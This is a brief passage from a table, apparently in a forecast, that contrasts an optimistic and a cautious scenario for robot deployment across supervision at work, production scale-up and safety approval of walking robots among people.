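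| Supervision at work | Customers reorder robots that run for weeks without an engineer nearby | Most sites remain pilots or keep engineers on hand |
| Production | Car makers convert plants, and reducer output grows well beyond double | Makers have spare capacity because few buyers have useful work for the robots |
| Safety approval | Full-sized walking robots work among people without barriers | Regulators still require barriers |
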